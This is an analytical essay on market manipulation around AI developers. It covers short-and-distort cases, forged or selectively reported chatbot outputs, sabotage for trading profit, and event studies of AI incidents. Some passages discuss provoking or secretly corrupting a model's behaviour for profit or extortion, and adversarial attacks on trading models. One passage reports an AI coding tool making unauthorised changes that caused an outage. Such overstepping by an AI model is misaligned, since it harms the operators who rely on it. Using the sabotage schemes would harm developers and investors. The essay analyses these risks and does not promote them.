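The jury rejected the SEC's allegations about other statements. According to Holland & Knight, it also cleared Lemelson of running an overall short-and-distort scheme and of breaking the law that governs investment advisers. A Justice Department brief quotes his prediction that Ligand faced its "biggest existential threat", but it was not among the three false statements. On appeal, he argued that his remarks about Viking were also opinions. The First Circuit disagreed, reasonably, since anyone can check whether an accountant has signed a balance sheet.

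Ligand's shares fell 16% in the days after Lemelson's first report and about 34% overall. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2022) put his fund's profit at $1,296,644 and imposed a five-year injunction and a $160,000 penalty, about an eighth of that profit. The first report came out three days before the radio interview, so some of the fall may not have been caused by any statement the jury found false. It is hard to set a penalty when only some of a trader's claims are false, because nobody can observe how far the shares would have fallen if the trader had published only the true ones.

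### Andrew Left and Citron Research

Andrew Left published stock commentary under the name Citron Research, which had more than 100,000 Twitter followers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he made at least $21 million between March 2018 and October 2023 by trading around his own publications. He would take a position, publish a dramatic claim with a target price, and close the position soon afterwards, often far from the target price. He often used cheap options that expired within days, which suited him because he chose when to publish.

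The SEC's *Complaint* (2024), from a parallel civil case, describes some of Left's trades. On 30 August 2018 he had a short position in Cronos, a Canadian cannabis company, and published a report that valued its shares at $3.50. Earlier drafts had given targets of $6, $5 and $7.50. He told a CNBC interviewer that he had closed a small part of his position and was still "extremely short", but according to the SEC, he had already closed more than three quarters of it. His average exit price was about $10, and he made about $500,000. The following January he tweeted that the streaming company Roku was "uninvestable" and closed his personal short position within nine minutes.

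Left used the same method to push prices up. In November 2018, with Nvidia trading at about $144, he bought call options that expired three days later, then tweeted that Citron was buying the stock and expected it to reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours after the tweet, he sold at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. Nvidia closed at $154 that day and fell back to $144 the next, a 4% loss for a follower who bought at $150.

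The SEC calculated that prices moved by more than 12% on average after 26 of Left's publications. It compared the closing price on the day of publication with the previous day's close, so the figure also includes the effect of any other news that day.

On 1 June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Left of one count of running a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four more. He faced up to 25 years in prison on the scheme count alone. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jurors had filled in an outdated form and convicted him of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. On 25 August, Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reported that the judge would sentence him on 31 August and that he intended to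 appeal. In the civil case, the SEC sought to permanently bar him from trading any security within five trading days of publishing about it.

In the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, a postal inspector describes the short seller Andrew Left's conduct as "Short-and-Distort". But according to the law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), prosecutors argued that he had misled readers about his own trading plans, and their case did not depend on showing that his reports were untrue.

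Some of the SEC's evidence suggests that Left also misled readers about the companies. In May 2019 he tweeted that Beyond Meat, then trading at about $87, would fall to $65. Ten days earlier he had told a colleague, "i think BYND goes to 100". Left testified that he believed everything he wrote, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. The message is not conclusive, because he could have changed his mind in ten days or expected the share to rise before it fell. His trades were easier to prove, because brokers record the time of every order.

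A trader who had found a genuine AI failure could still mislead investors by lying about their own trading plans. The trader might publish an authentic transcript, announce a plan to stay short until the developer lost half its value, and close the position five minutes later. Investors who copied the trade would have relied on a false statement.

### Measuring how common distortion is

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so court records cannot show how common short-and-distort is. Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to measure it in *Short and Distort* (2020). He compared 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017, with share prices and options trading at the time. On average, prices fell after an attack and then rebounded sharply. Mitts concluded from the options trading that the attackers were probably manipulating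 the price. He also compared writing styles and found signs that attackers who had lost credibility switched to new pseudonyms.

Mitts estimated that the attacks caused more than $20.1 billion of mispricing, or about $11.7 million per attack. This is the amount by which the companies' market values were temporarily wrong, not the amount investors lost. Shareholders who kept their shares through the dip lost nothing, and those who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers.

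Prices would rebound after a false report, but they could also rebound because investors had overreacted to a true one, or because short sellers were buying back shares. The study is therefore better evidence about pseudonymous attacks as a group than about any particular author. Securities Lawyer 101's *Andrew Left of Citron Research Indicted by the DOJ*, a post on a law firm's blog, reports that quite a few financial professionals criticised the study. It adds that Mitts's accusations about Israeli short sellers rested on a misunderstanding of Israel's currency. That mistake does not explain why the prices in his sample rebounded.

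### Forged and misleading model outputs

None of these cases involved the behaviour of an AI model, but a trader could fake a model's output with less effort than Jakob put into his press release. Anyone can edit a chatbot's reply in a web browser and then take a screenshot. People post screenshots of chatbots all the time, so a fake one would not look suspicious. AI also makes the rest of the campaign easier to produce. McDermott's *Short of Human*, a law firm's guide, warns that generative AI can produce realistic but fake short attacks that cause sharp falls in share prices.

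A fake transcript is also harder to disprove than a fake resignation. Emulex could show that its chief executive was still in the job, but an AI developer would have to show that a conversation never took place, possibly without knowing which account the trader claims to have used. The developer may be able to search its records, but that takes time, and investors would have to trust what it reported. A trader who moved as quickly as Left did with Roku would have closed the position long before the search was finished.

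Real outputs can also mislead. A trader might hide the prompts that led to an answer, present a staged safety test as something that happened to a customer, or use output from a version that the developer has since replaced. Some chatbots let users share a link to a conversation on the developer's own website. Such a link is good evidence that the model wrote the text, but it doesn't show how many other conversations the trader discarded.

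### What a report should disclose about the number of attempts

Suppose a trader asks a model a dangerous question 2,000 times and gets one harmful answer. A reader who sees only that answer will probably assume that it came on the first attempt or soon after. A model that fails once in 2,000 attempts on average has only a 0.05% chance of failing on the first, so the reader will conclude that the real failure rate is much higher. If the trader reveals all 2,000 attempts, the reader has no reason to draw that conclusion.

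The trader could describe the same test in several ways:

| Wording in the report | How accurate it is |
|---|---|
| The model gives this answer when users ask this question | False, because it did not do so in 1,999 of 2,000 attempts |
| The model gave this answer | True, but misleading without the number of attempts |
| The model gave this answer once in 2,000 attempts | Accurate, but it does not reveal whether the attempts were identical |
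| The test used 40 wordings, 50 times each, and one wording produced one harmful answer | Accurate, and detailed enough for someone else to plan a repeat |

The last version matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. One wording produced a harmful answer in one of 50 attempts, or 2%, while the other 39 wordings produced none. That might be luck, since the trader picked out this wording only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested again. If 500 new attempts produce ten more harmful answers, the 2% rate is probably about right, and the original figure of one in 2,000 made the model look much safer against that wording than it is. If they produce none, the true rate is probably below 0.6%.

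Even if all 2,000 attempts were identical, one failure would be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 79,000 to about one in 360. An honest report would therefore describe one in 2,000 as a rough estimate and disclose both the trader's financial position and the details needed to repeat the test.

A low failure rate is more reassuring for some harms than for others. If a model gives bad medical advice once in every 2,000 answers, very few of the customers who ask will be harmed. But a criminal seeking instructions for a weapon can keep trying, and at one cent per attempt, 2,000 attempts cost $20. A short seller could fairly call that a serious weakness, provided they also reported how many attempts it took.

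### Accurate critics accused of distortion

Short sellers complain that companies accuse them of distortion to silence accurate criticism. St. Jude accused Muddy Waters of spreading false information, but the FDA later confirmed that St. Jude's transmitter was vulnerable. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned short sales of Wirecard, a payments company, and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on its accounts. Wirecard collapsed the next year after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

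In January 2020 an anonymous report accused Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, of faking its sales. Left, who this time had bet on the shares rising, tweeted that the report would "fall short on accuracy" and that his own evidence confirmed the company's finances. That April, Luckin disclosed that an internal investigation had found hundreds of millions of dollars in fabricated sales. The case is also a reason not to treat anonymity as a sign of dishonesty, as readers of Mitts's study might.

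These cases are famous because the critics turned out to be right, so they cannot show how often that happens. Owen Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* (2012) provides broader evidence from companies that had used lawsuits, threats and other methods against short sellers. Over the following year, their shares returned about two percentage points a month less than market movements would predict, or roughly a fifth of their value in total. Many of these companies were probably overvalued, as the short sellers had thought, but poor returns do not prove that every accusation was true.

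Left's conviction has made short sellers more worried. He told a journalist that the jury had convicted him "for telling the truth and making a profit", according to Moneywise's *Famed short-seller Andrew Left says he was 'criminally convicted'*. Fenwick notes that regulators pursued some of Left's targets for fraudulent practices. It also advises companies that the verdict may help them against short sellers whose research would be hard to prove false. A company could therefore threaten an accurate critic over the timing of the critic's trades without answering the criticism.

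Left had warned readers that he might trade at any time, but prosecutors argued that he should have said he would. Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, thinks the judge was wrong to let the jury consider whether Left should have revealed his plans to close positions. Block's firm now warns that it intends to start closing most, "possibly all", of its position as soon as it publishes. Institutional Investor reports that some investors are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to keep investing in activist short selling. This suggests the verdict could reduce the supply of critical research, although nobody has measured such an effect. An honest short seller loses little by clearly warning readers about trading plans, and such a warning would have removed much of the case against Left.

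AI developers could also try to protect their share prices by accusing honest critics of distortion, and the accusation would sound plausible because their models' outputs vary randomly. If a researcher truthfully reports a failure that occurs once in 2,000 attempts, the developer could easily repeat the request hundreds of times without seeing it. A developer that called the report a fabrication after ten attempts would itself be making an unsupported claim.

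## Causing a failure in order to profit from it

Sabotage for trading profit means harming a company to gain from a bet that its share price will fall. The saboteur might set a fire, poison a product, launch a cyberattack or, if the target is an AI developer, cause one of its models to fail.

A saboteur creates a real problem, whereas Muddy Waters did not create the flaws in St. Jude's implants and Mark Jakob only pretended that Emulex's chief executive had resigned. Profiting from the bet must also be one of the saboteur's motives. An angry customer who attacks an AI developer's servers and happens to own an inverse fund commits a crime, but not sabotage for trading profit. Sabotaging an AI developer also doesn't always cause an AI failure. A hacker who locks the payroll system harms the company, but its models still work normally.

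### Known cases

In March 1986 Edward Marks, a 24-year-old former trainee at a stockbroker, allegedly bought 2,360 put options on SmithKline Beckman, an American drug company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stock Trader Charged With Pill Tampering*. He put rat poison, in doses too small to kill anyone, in capsules of three of the company's medicines in Orlando and Houston. He then made anonymous calls to police and news organisations, claiming that the capsules contained cyanide. Nobody was hurt, and Marks failed to push the share price down. A judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Californian Gets 27 Years in Drug-Capsule Poison Scheme*. His crime was partly sabotage and partly a hoax like Jakob's, since he caused a real problem and then exaggerated it.

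Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at UBS PaineWebber, an American stockbroking firm owned by the Swiss bank UBS. He had expected a bonus of $50,000 and received $32,500. Over several months he wrote a logic bomb, a program that stays hidden until a set moment and then does damage, and planted it on about 1,000 of the firm's computers. On 22 February 2002 he resigned and went straight to his broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), he bet against UBS shares with 318 put option contracts, which cost $21,762 and expired on 15 March. On the morning of 4 March, the program began deleting files.

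PaineWebber spent more than $3 million on assessing and repairing the damage, but UBS's shares stayed stable and Duronio lost his whole stake. The repairs came to about 0.006% of the bank's $50 billion value, so even a shareholder who knew the cost would have had little reason to sell. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006) reports that investigators linked the program to Duronio's home computer. One of his brokers testified that he had talked about getting even, and another testified that he had insisted on betting $20,000 that the shares would plummet within days. A jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution.

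There is much less evidence for a case from 2010. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a 2026 post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, mentions somebody who shorted a medium-sized European company and then poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the authorities caught the poisoner. The post doesn't name the company or the poisoner, or say how large the bet was or what happened to the shares. No independent account seems to be available, so the case is weak evidence.

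On 11 April 2017 a 28-year-old man, whom the German press called Sergej W., used borrowed money to buy put options on Borussia Dortmund, a football club with listed shares. That evening he set off three bombs beside the team's bus as it left its hotel for a match against Monaco. The explosions injured a player, Marc Bartra, who missed four weeks. The shares fell 5.5%, from €5.738 to a low of €5.421, according to SBS's *Dortmund bus attack*. investingLive's *Disturbing news about the German football bombing last week* points out that they fell further after Dortmund lost the postponed match, so he would have done better by betting on a defeat.

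Accounts of the profit he wanted vary widely. He told the court that he had hoped for tens of thousands of euros, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) gives a possible gain of more than half a million, and the historian Richard Roberts, in *Old Money*, gives €4 million. Press reports say he bought 15,000 options for about €78,000, or €5.20 each. That is almost the price of a share, so each option must have covered many shares. If each covered 100, as American contracts do, the options cost about five cents a share. He would then have made €500,000 if the shares had ended 39 cents below the strike price, and €4 million if they had ended €2.72 below it. For the larger profit, the club would have had to lose about half its value, which may be what he expected if he meant to kill the team.

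He denied wanting to hurt anyone, but the court convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder. A tip from someone in the financial sector had helped the police find him, according to The New Arab's *Dortmund bus bombing carried out by market 'speculator'*. He had placed the trade from an internet address at the team's hotel, where he was staying.

Two months before the Dortmund bombing, American agents arrested Mark Barnett, a Florida man who had hidden at least ten bombs in food packaging. He had offered someone $10,000 to put them on the shelves of the retail chain Target. The recruit gave them to the authorities instead, so investors had nothing to react to. Barnett received 40 years in prison.

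It is not clear what position he held. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marion County Man Indicted On Arson And Destructive Device Charges* (2017), he told the recruit that he had already bought options and expected the shares to plunge. *Convicted Sex Offender Sentenced to 40 Years for Plot to Bomb Target Stores*, a release from ATF, the U.S. agency that investigates explosives crimes, instead describes a plan to buy shares cheaply after the explosions and wait for them to recover, as does Euronews (2018). He may have intended to do both. Buying after the fall requires no bet against the company, so it is outside the usual definition of sabotage for trading profit, although the motive is the same.

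### Robin Hanson's explanation

None of these people is known to have made the large profit he wanted. Hanson argued in a chapter of *Information Markets* (2006), edited by Hahn and Tetlock, that this kind of sabotage is rare because it is a bad way to make money, and he returned to the subject in his 2026 post. In his view, the people who could do the damage seldom have the money for a large bet, and anyone who recruits them risks exposure. A single attack may not move the share price enough, and a criminal who can hurt a company needs less money to extort it than to bet against its shares.

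In 2006 Hanson knew of no one who had profited from sabotage by trading in financial markets, and Duronio was the closest example he could find. He did not mention Marks, who had pleaded guilty to a very similar crime 20 years earlier. This omission shows that even a specialist who searches for cases can miss a public one, although Marks doesn't refute Hanson's argument, because he failed too.

Hanson was writing about factories, airlines and computer networks. Some of his reasons are weaker for AI models, and others are stronger.

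### Skill and money rarely meet in one person

A person who wants to profit from sabotage needs the ability to cause harm and enough money to make the bet worthwhile. A skilled saboteur and a willing investor have trouble finding each other because both have to keep the plan secret. Hanson contrasts this with murder for life insurance, where the same person can buy the policy and commit the crime.

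Duronio had the skill to carry out the sabotage but little money to bet on it. His 318 contracts covered 31,800 shares, so each dollar that UBS fell below the strike price would have earned him $31,800. A hedge fund could have placed a bet a hundred times as large, but it would have needed to find an angry administrator to carry out the sabotage.

This obstacle is smaller for some AI failures. One person in any country, with a laptop and an ordinary account, can get a chatbot to produce something harmful or embarrassing without entering a building or buying explosives. Listed options on Anthropic let that person place a bet with a few hundred dollars, so personal savings can cover the whole plan.

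However, investors already expect the failures that are easiest to provoke, so a saboteur who caused another would achieve very little. To alarm investors, the failure would probably have to be of a new kind, affect many customers at once, or continue after the developer tried to fix it.

Causing a failure like that usually takes more than a user account. The saboteur might need to influence what a model learns, change the instructions it runs on, or reach the systems that customers have connected to it. Fewer people can do these things, and most of them work for the developer, its suppliers or its customers. The person most likely to have the skill, access and motive is therefore an insider with a grievance, like Duronio.

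Many insiders would lose money from a failure, though. Hanson discusses a company that lets its staff bet on whether a project will finish on time. If an employee would gain $200 from timely completion, the company can safely let that employee hold a bet that pays $100 for a delay, because finishing on time is still worth more. Shares have the same effect at an AI developer. An engineer with 5,000 shares worth $80 each loses $40,000 when the price falls by 10%, and would need to gain more than that on puts to come out ahead. Contractors who own no shares and employees who have just resigned and sold all of theirs have no such loss to make up.

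Duronio's anger also matters because Hanson's explanation is mainly about profit. Poor odds are less of a deterrent to someone who already wants to hurt a company and for whom the trade is only a bonus. Some people strongly object to AI developers for reasons unrelated to share prices, and one of them who also placed a bet might go ahead with a plan that a purely financial criminal would reject.

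### Every recruit could go to the police

An investor who cannot do the damage personally has to ask someone else, who may report the offer instead of accepting it. Barnett needed only one recruit, and that person turned him in. If one in five people would report such an offer to the police, an investor who approaches five people has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being reported by at least one of them.

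Someone who provokes a model failure from home needs no recruits, so no accomplice can betray them. An AI agent might also do work that once required an accomplice. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers may keep a record of the request, but no outside company sees what the agent does if it runs from downloaded weights on the criminal's own computer. For failures that require inside access, the risk of betrayal remains much as Hanson described it, because an outsider who offers money to a developer's engineers or contractors has to trust every one of them.

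Marks, Duronio and Sergej W. worked alone, but their trades helped to give them away. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Man Held in Contac Poisoning* reports that stock purchases linked Marks to the capsules. Duronio's brokers remembered what he had said, and the Dortmund investigators got their tip from the financial sector. Even a saboteur with no accomplice has to trade through a broker, who keeps records. Hanson's 2026 post therefore argues that investigators who suspect a crime should be able to obtain trading records. He also mentions the search for people who traded ahead of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found none with advance knowledge.

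Trading records are most useful once investigators know a crime has taken place. Three bombs beside a bus are obviously a crime, but chatbots can give harmful answers without any sabotage. A developer might therefore treat an induced failure as an ordinary fault, in which case nobody would check who had bought put options.

### One act may not move the price

A single bet on a share price is unreliable even when the sabotage works as planned, because prices move for many unrelated reasons and good news can cancel the effect of an attack. Duronio's program deleted files on more than 1,000 computers, but UBS shareholders hardly reacted.

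The arithmetic is easiest to see with a simplified put. Suppose it costs $20,000 and pays $100,000 if the shares fall sharply within a month, but nothing otherwise. If ordinary events give a 20% chance of such a fall, the price is fair, since 0.20 × $100,000 = $20,000. Now suppose that an act of sabotage raises the chance to 25%. The saboteur's expected profit is

0.25 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $5,000

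So the sabotage makes money on average, before counting any punishment. But the saboteur loses the $20,000 three times out of four and risks prison every time, so few people capable of this kind of damage would take those risks for $5,000.

A saboteur who could repeat the bet 100 times, with unconnected acts against different companies, would make $500,000 on average but would still have about a one-in-ten chance of losing money overall. This is why Hanson thinks a saboteur would need a large portfolio of acts to be reasonably confident of a profit. He adds that people who can commit one act of sabotage usually can't commit a whole series. Duronio, for example, could attack PaineWebber because he worked there, but he had no similar access to 99 other companies.

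AI weakens this point in one respect, because a single person could provoke 100 model failures in less time than it takes to plan one fire. But these would not be 100 independent chances to profit, since investors who ignored the first embarrassing chatbot answer would have little reason to react to the fiftieth. The developer might also notice a pattern, close the person's accounts and fix the weakness.

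A failure that reached many customers could have a larger effect than Duronio's attack on PaineWebber, which damaged the computers of one firm within a much larger bank. If one of an AI developer's main models began to corrupt customers' work, the developer could lose far more in business than it spent on repairs. Investors would also want to know whether the developer could find the cause. Returning to an earlier version might end the failure within hours, but customers would have a reason to stay away if the developer couldn't explain what had happened.

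A saboteur holding puts also could not control how investors interpreted the failure, and would have to guess in advance. If the developer quickly announced that a criminal had caused it, some investors might blame the criminal and buy the shares back. Others might conclude that a model one criminal could corrupt was never worth much to a business.

### Extortion needs less money

A criminal who can damage a company can extort it instead of betting against its shares. Demonstrating the threat and demanding payment requires almost no capital and doesn't depend on how investors react. But in 2006 Hanson thought extortion was more likely to be detected than sabotage combined with a bet, because the criminal has to contact the victim and collect the money.

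Out-Law's *Poisoned-pudding blackmailer uncovered by anonymiser* describes a man who poisoned two puddings made by Campina, a Dutch dairy company, and left them in a supermarket. He wrote to Campina too late to stop a customer from eating one and falling ill. He used an anonymising service to hide his identity when he collected a message from a website, but the FBI visited the service, and the police arrested him.

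Extortion has since become easier to carry out at a distance. Ransomware groups use software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, usually in cryptocurrency. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. They can attack companies in other countries without meeting anyone, whereas a trader still needs an account with a broker or an exchange, so the trader may no longer have the lower risk of being caught.

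In April 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide tried to combine the two methods. It offered to tell traders about listed companies that had refused to pay, before it published their names, so that the traders could bet against them. The group would cause the harm and strangers would supply the money, two roles that Hanson thought secrecy would keep apart. But those strangers would have had to trust a criminal group and trade just before a crime that the police would investigate. No trade based on the offer appears to have become public. The group may have cared more about frightening its victims, who would face a falling share price as well as the loss of their data.

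In his 2026 post, Hanson says the closest thing he can find to successful sabotage is selling a company's shares and then attacking it with ransomware or data theft, or threatening to. He gives no example with a known profit. One reader replied on Overcoming Bias that such attacks are much harder to trace than older kinds of sabotage, which is plausible, but the reader gave no evidence. Another asked how often victims pay, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

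Someone who can make an AI model fail could try to extort its developer. Extortion works against developers without listed shares, such as OpenAI, and a large developer might pay more than a small put position could earn. But the criminal has to prove that the threat is real, and the proof may reveal enough for the developer to remove it. A person with a single jailbreak would probably have little leverage, because the developer could block it and refuse to pay. A person who had secretly corrupted a model could make a more serious threat, at least until the developer replaced the model with a clean version. Some developers also pay for reports of flaws, so a skilled person may be able to earn money legally.

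### Cases that nobody counted

Hanson concludes that sabotage succeeds only in the rare cases where one person can trade with their own money, cause the harm personally and feel safe from detection. Several readers replied that the evidence doesn't justify this confidence. A successful saboteur would have good reason to keep quiet, and a list of convictions leaves out anyone the police never suspected. One reader argued that if people have a rational incentive to do something, we should assume that some of them do it.

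The objection is sound, but the number of missing cases can be roughly bounded. The record from 1986 onwards contains five cases, including the poorly documented poisoning. If the authorities caught half of all saboteurs, there would have been about ten cases, and if they caught one in ten, about 50. Even 50 cases in 40 years would be rare, at slightly more than one a year among many thousands of listed companies. Sabotage would be common only if the authorities caught very few saboteurs, which is hard to believe of bombings and poisonings because the police investigate them thoroughly. The economist Max Otte took a similar view after the Dortmund attack, saying in DW's *Dortmund attacker's profit motive* (2017) that such acts were very rare but not unique.

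Police are more likely to miss nearly all sabotage when the harm looks like an accident. They may never investigate a worwho loosens a valve or introduces a software fault, or someone who makes an AI model misbehave. The small number of known cases is therefore better evidence that people seldom bomb companies for profit than that they would seldom interfere with AI models. Anthropic also listed its shares so recently that the lack of a known case against it is almost no evidence that the risk is low.

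Another reader replied to Hanson with examples of harm that is legal. A business could short a rival and then open a competing shop next door. The backers of a casino or a polluting factory could bet against nearby businesses that it would hurt, and a legislator could short a company before passing a bill against it. Someone else suggested organising a public boycott. When asked for evidence that such trades happen, the first reader had none for the business examples but mentioned members of Congress who profit from knowing about future laws. When someone objected that insider trading is different from sabotage, a reader answered that it becomes sabotage when the short seller also causes the harm.

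That definition is too broad. If a retailer opens a shop because it expects to sell more goods, the harm to its rival is ordinary competition, even if the retailer also shorts the rival's shares. Opening the shop is sabotage for trading profit if it would not be worthwhile without the short position. Similarly, suppose a large bank shorts an AI developer's shares, then cancels its contract with the developer because a competitor offers a better model. The bank has traded on knowledge of its own plans, but it has not sabotaged the developer. It would be sabotage if the bank were happy with the contract and ended it as publicly as possible to make the shares fall.

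Most of the obstacles in Hanson's explanation also don't apply when the harm is legal. The bank doesn't need to recruit criminals, its decision could measurably affect the developer's revenue, and it can afford a large position. It would have less to fear from an investigation than Duronio did, although securities law may still restrict the trade. Even if such conduct were common, it wouldn't appear in a list of criminal convictions.

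### Deceiving the models that investors use

*The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone could cause a crash without first harming a company, by deceiving the machine learning models that investment firms use to forecast prices. The attacker would trade in a few shares to change their prices slightly, in a pattern chosen to make the models predict a steep fall. If enough firms sold in response, prices would fall as predicted.

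The idea relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a model to make a large mistake. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier identified it as a gibbon. Later work found that an input designed to fool one model often fools others that learned from similar data. Forecasting models are vulnerable too, and researchers have designed such inputs for algorithms that trade shares in large American companies.

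Hofweber and colleagues combine these findings into an argument, but they did not test the whole attack. They assume that the private models at investment firms resemble one that an outsider could train on public data, that firms would sell when those models predict a fall, and that other investors would not quickly buy the cheaper shares. Each assumption is possible, but the earlier experiments do not show that they hold in real markets. The main version of the attack is also expected to lose money, so it would suit a hostile government better than a trader.

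They also describe a version that targets one company, in which the attacker first shorts its shares. This could be profitable, but they admit it is hard to predict whether the gain would exceed the cost of moving the price. Thinly traded shares are generally much easier to influence, so a heavily traded company like Anthropic would be an expensive target. A successful attack would be trade-based manipulation rather than sabotage, because it would not harm the company or its products.

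Hanson's 2006 chapter gives a reason to doubt that such a fall would last. He argues that when people trade to distort a price, better-informed traders can profit by correcting it, and he cites a review in which attempts at manipulation had little visible effect beyond a short transition. Hofweber and colleagues reply, in effect, that a fall caused in this way would be difficult to recognise, since the models' forecasts would turn out to be accurate. That reply is weaker for a single company, because buyers could see that its customers and revenue had not changed. But a short seller needs the price to stay low only long enough to buy the shares back, so a correction that took a few hours could come too late to prevent the profit.

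## How far AI failures move share prices

Someone who bets against an AI developer profits from an AI failure only if the failure lowers the share price by more than the bet costs. The closest comparable events that have been measured well are data breaches and software flaws, and most studies find that they lower a large company's share price by about 1% or less on average. In Anthropic's first two weeks of trading, its share price repeatedly moved by several times that much in a day, with no reported failure of its models.

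### Measuring an abnormal return

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first work out how the share usually moves with the market, then predict its return on the day of the news. The abnormal return is the part that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Suppose an AI developer has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. On the day a chatbot failure becomes public, the market falls 2% and the developer's shares fall 5%. The formula predicts a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is the remaining −2%, although a journalist might attribute the whole 5% fall to the failure.

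Researchers often add up the abnormal returns from the day before the news to the day after, because news can leak early and investors can react late. A longer window also includes more unrelated price movement. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 5%, the standard deviation of its three-day returns is 5% × √3, or almost 9%.

The formula removes general market movements but not other news about the same company. If the developer also reports weak sales that day, the abnormal return reflects both announcements. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the window must be short enough to exclude other important news. Even then, an event study measures the cost investors expect, not the actual cost, and it leaves out unannounced incidents.

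AI failures can also be hard to date. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes a 13-hour disruption of an Amazon cloud service in December 2025 after the company's coding tool made unauthorised changes. The tool's role became public about two months later, and Amazon blamed user error. Investors could have reacted to the outage in December and to its cause in February, so a study using only one date could miss part of the effect.

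A share's estimated abnormal return also depends on the index it is compared with. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 after it announced manufacturing delays. Shares in its competitor AMD rose, so an industry index that included AMD would have made Intel's abnormal fall look too large. If one developer's failure instead made investors doubt all AI models, an index of AI companies would fall as well, and the developer's abnormal return would look too small. Johannesson and colleagues suggest leaving affected competitors out of the index, or looking at price movements within the day.

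### Studies of AI incidents

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, with larger falls at small companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures lowered prices the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order makes sense if investors care mainly about sales, because customers stop paying for a service that gives wrong answers, but the people harmed by an unfair service are often not its customers.

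Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger effect in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*. The average abnormal return was −21.04% after AI incidents at five American financial companies, while the financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days. Five companies are too few to show reliably how a typical AI failure affects share prices, since one fall of 80% and four of 6.3% would give the same average.

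Some newer research concerns AI's successes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of how 31 companies' shares reacted to news about AI agents in early 2026, found that investors did not treat all older businesses alike. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell in February 2026 after Anthropic released a tool for legal work, according to Johannesson and colleagues. A working product can evidently lower other companies' share prices more than many failures lower the developer's own.

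Investors may react less to failures they have been warned about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that found smaller price reactions when a company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. If disclosure softens price reactions, they should have weakened over this period, but Song and colleagues found that more recent failures hurt share prices more. Both findings could be true if companies now depend more on AI, so that each failure threatens more of their revenue.

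Data from Allmendinger and colleagues help to explain why the evidence is thin, although they did not measure share prices. Of the 9,001 AI incidents they collected, dating from 2016 to September 2026, three quarters involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Five very large companies accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to company filings, and one incident is usually small compared with businesses of that size.

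New incidents are also common. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 between May and July 2026, more than one a day, so another ordinary failure is hardly news to investors. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) points out that nobody consistently tracks what these incidents cost. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from studies of breaches and software flaws.

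### Data breaches and software flaws

Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Over a three-day window, the average abnormal return was between about −0.7% and −0.9%, depending on the method. Earlier studies had found similar falls and treated them as statistically significant. But cyber incidents can make share prices more volatile, and the affected companies' shares tend to move together, so ordinary tests overstate the strength of the evidence. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average fall was no longer statistically significant.

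Data breaches had a clearer effect, averaging −1.3%. The average loss was $1.9 billion, but the median was only $105 million, so a few very large losses account for most of the total. A trader who picked a breach at random would usually see a much smaller loss than average.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 incidents that companies reported to the SEC as material. From the day before the report to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell 3.07% on average. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Block did not subtract market movements, so these are not abnormal returns, and some companies appear in the sample more than once. Still, the difference between small and large companies agrees with Song and colleagues' finding for AI failures.

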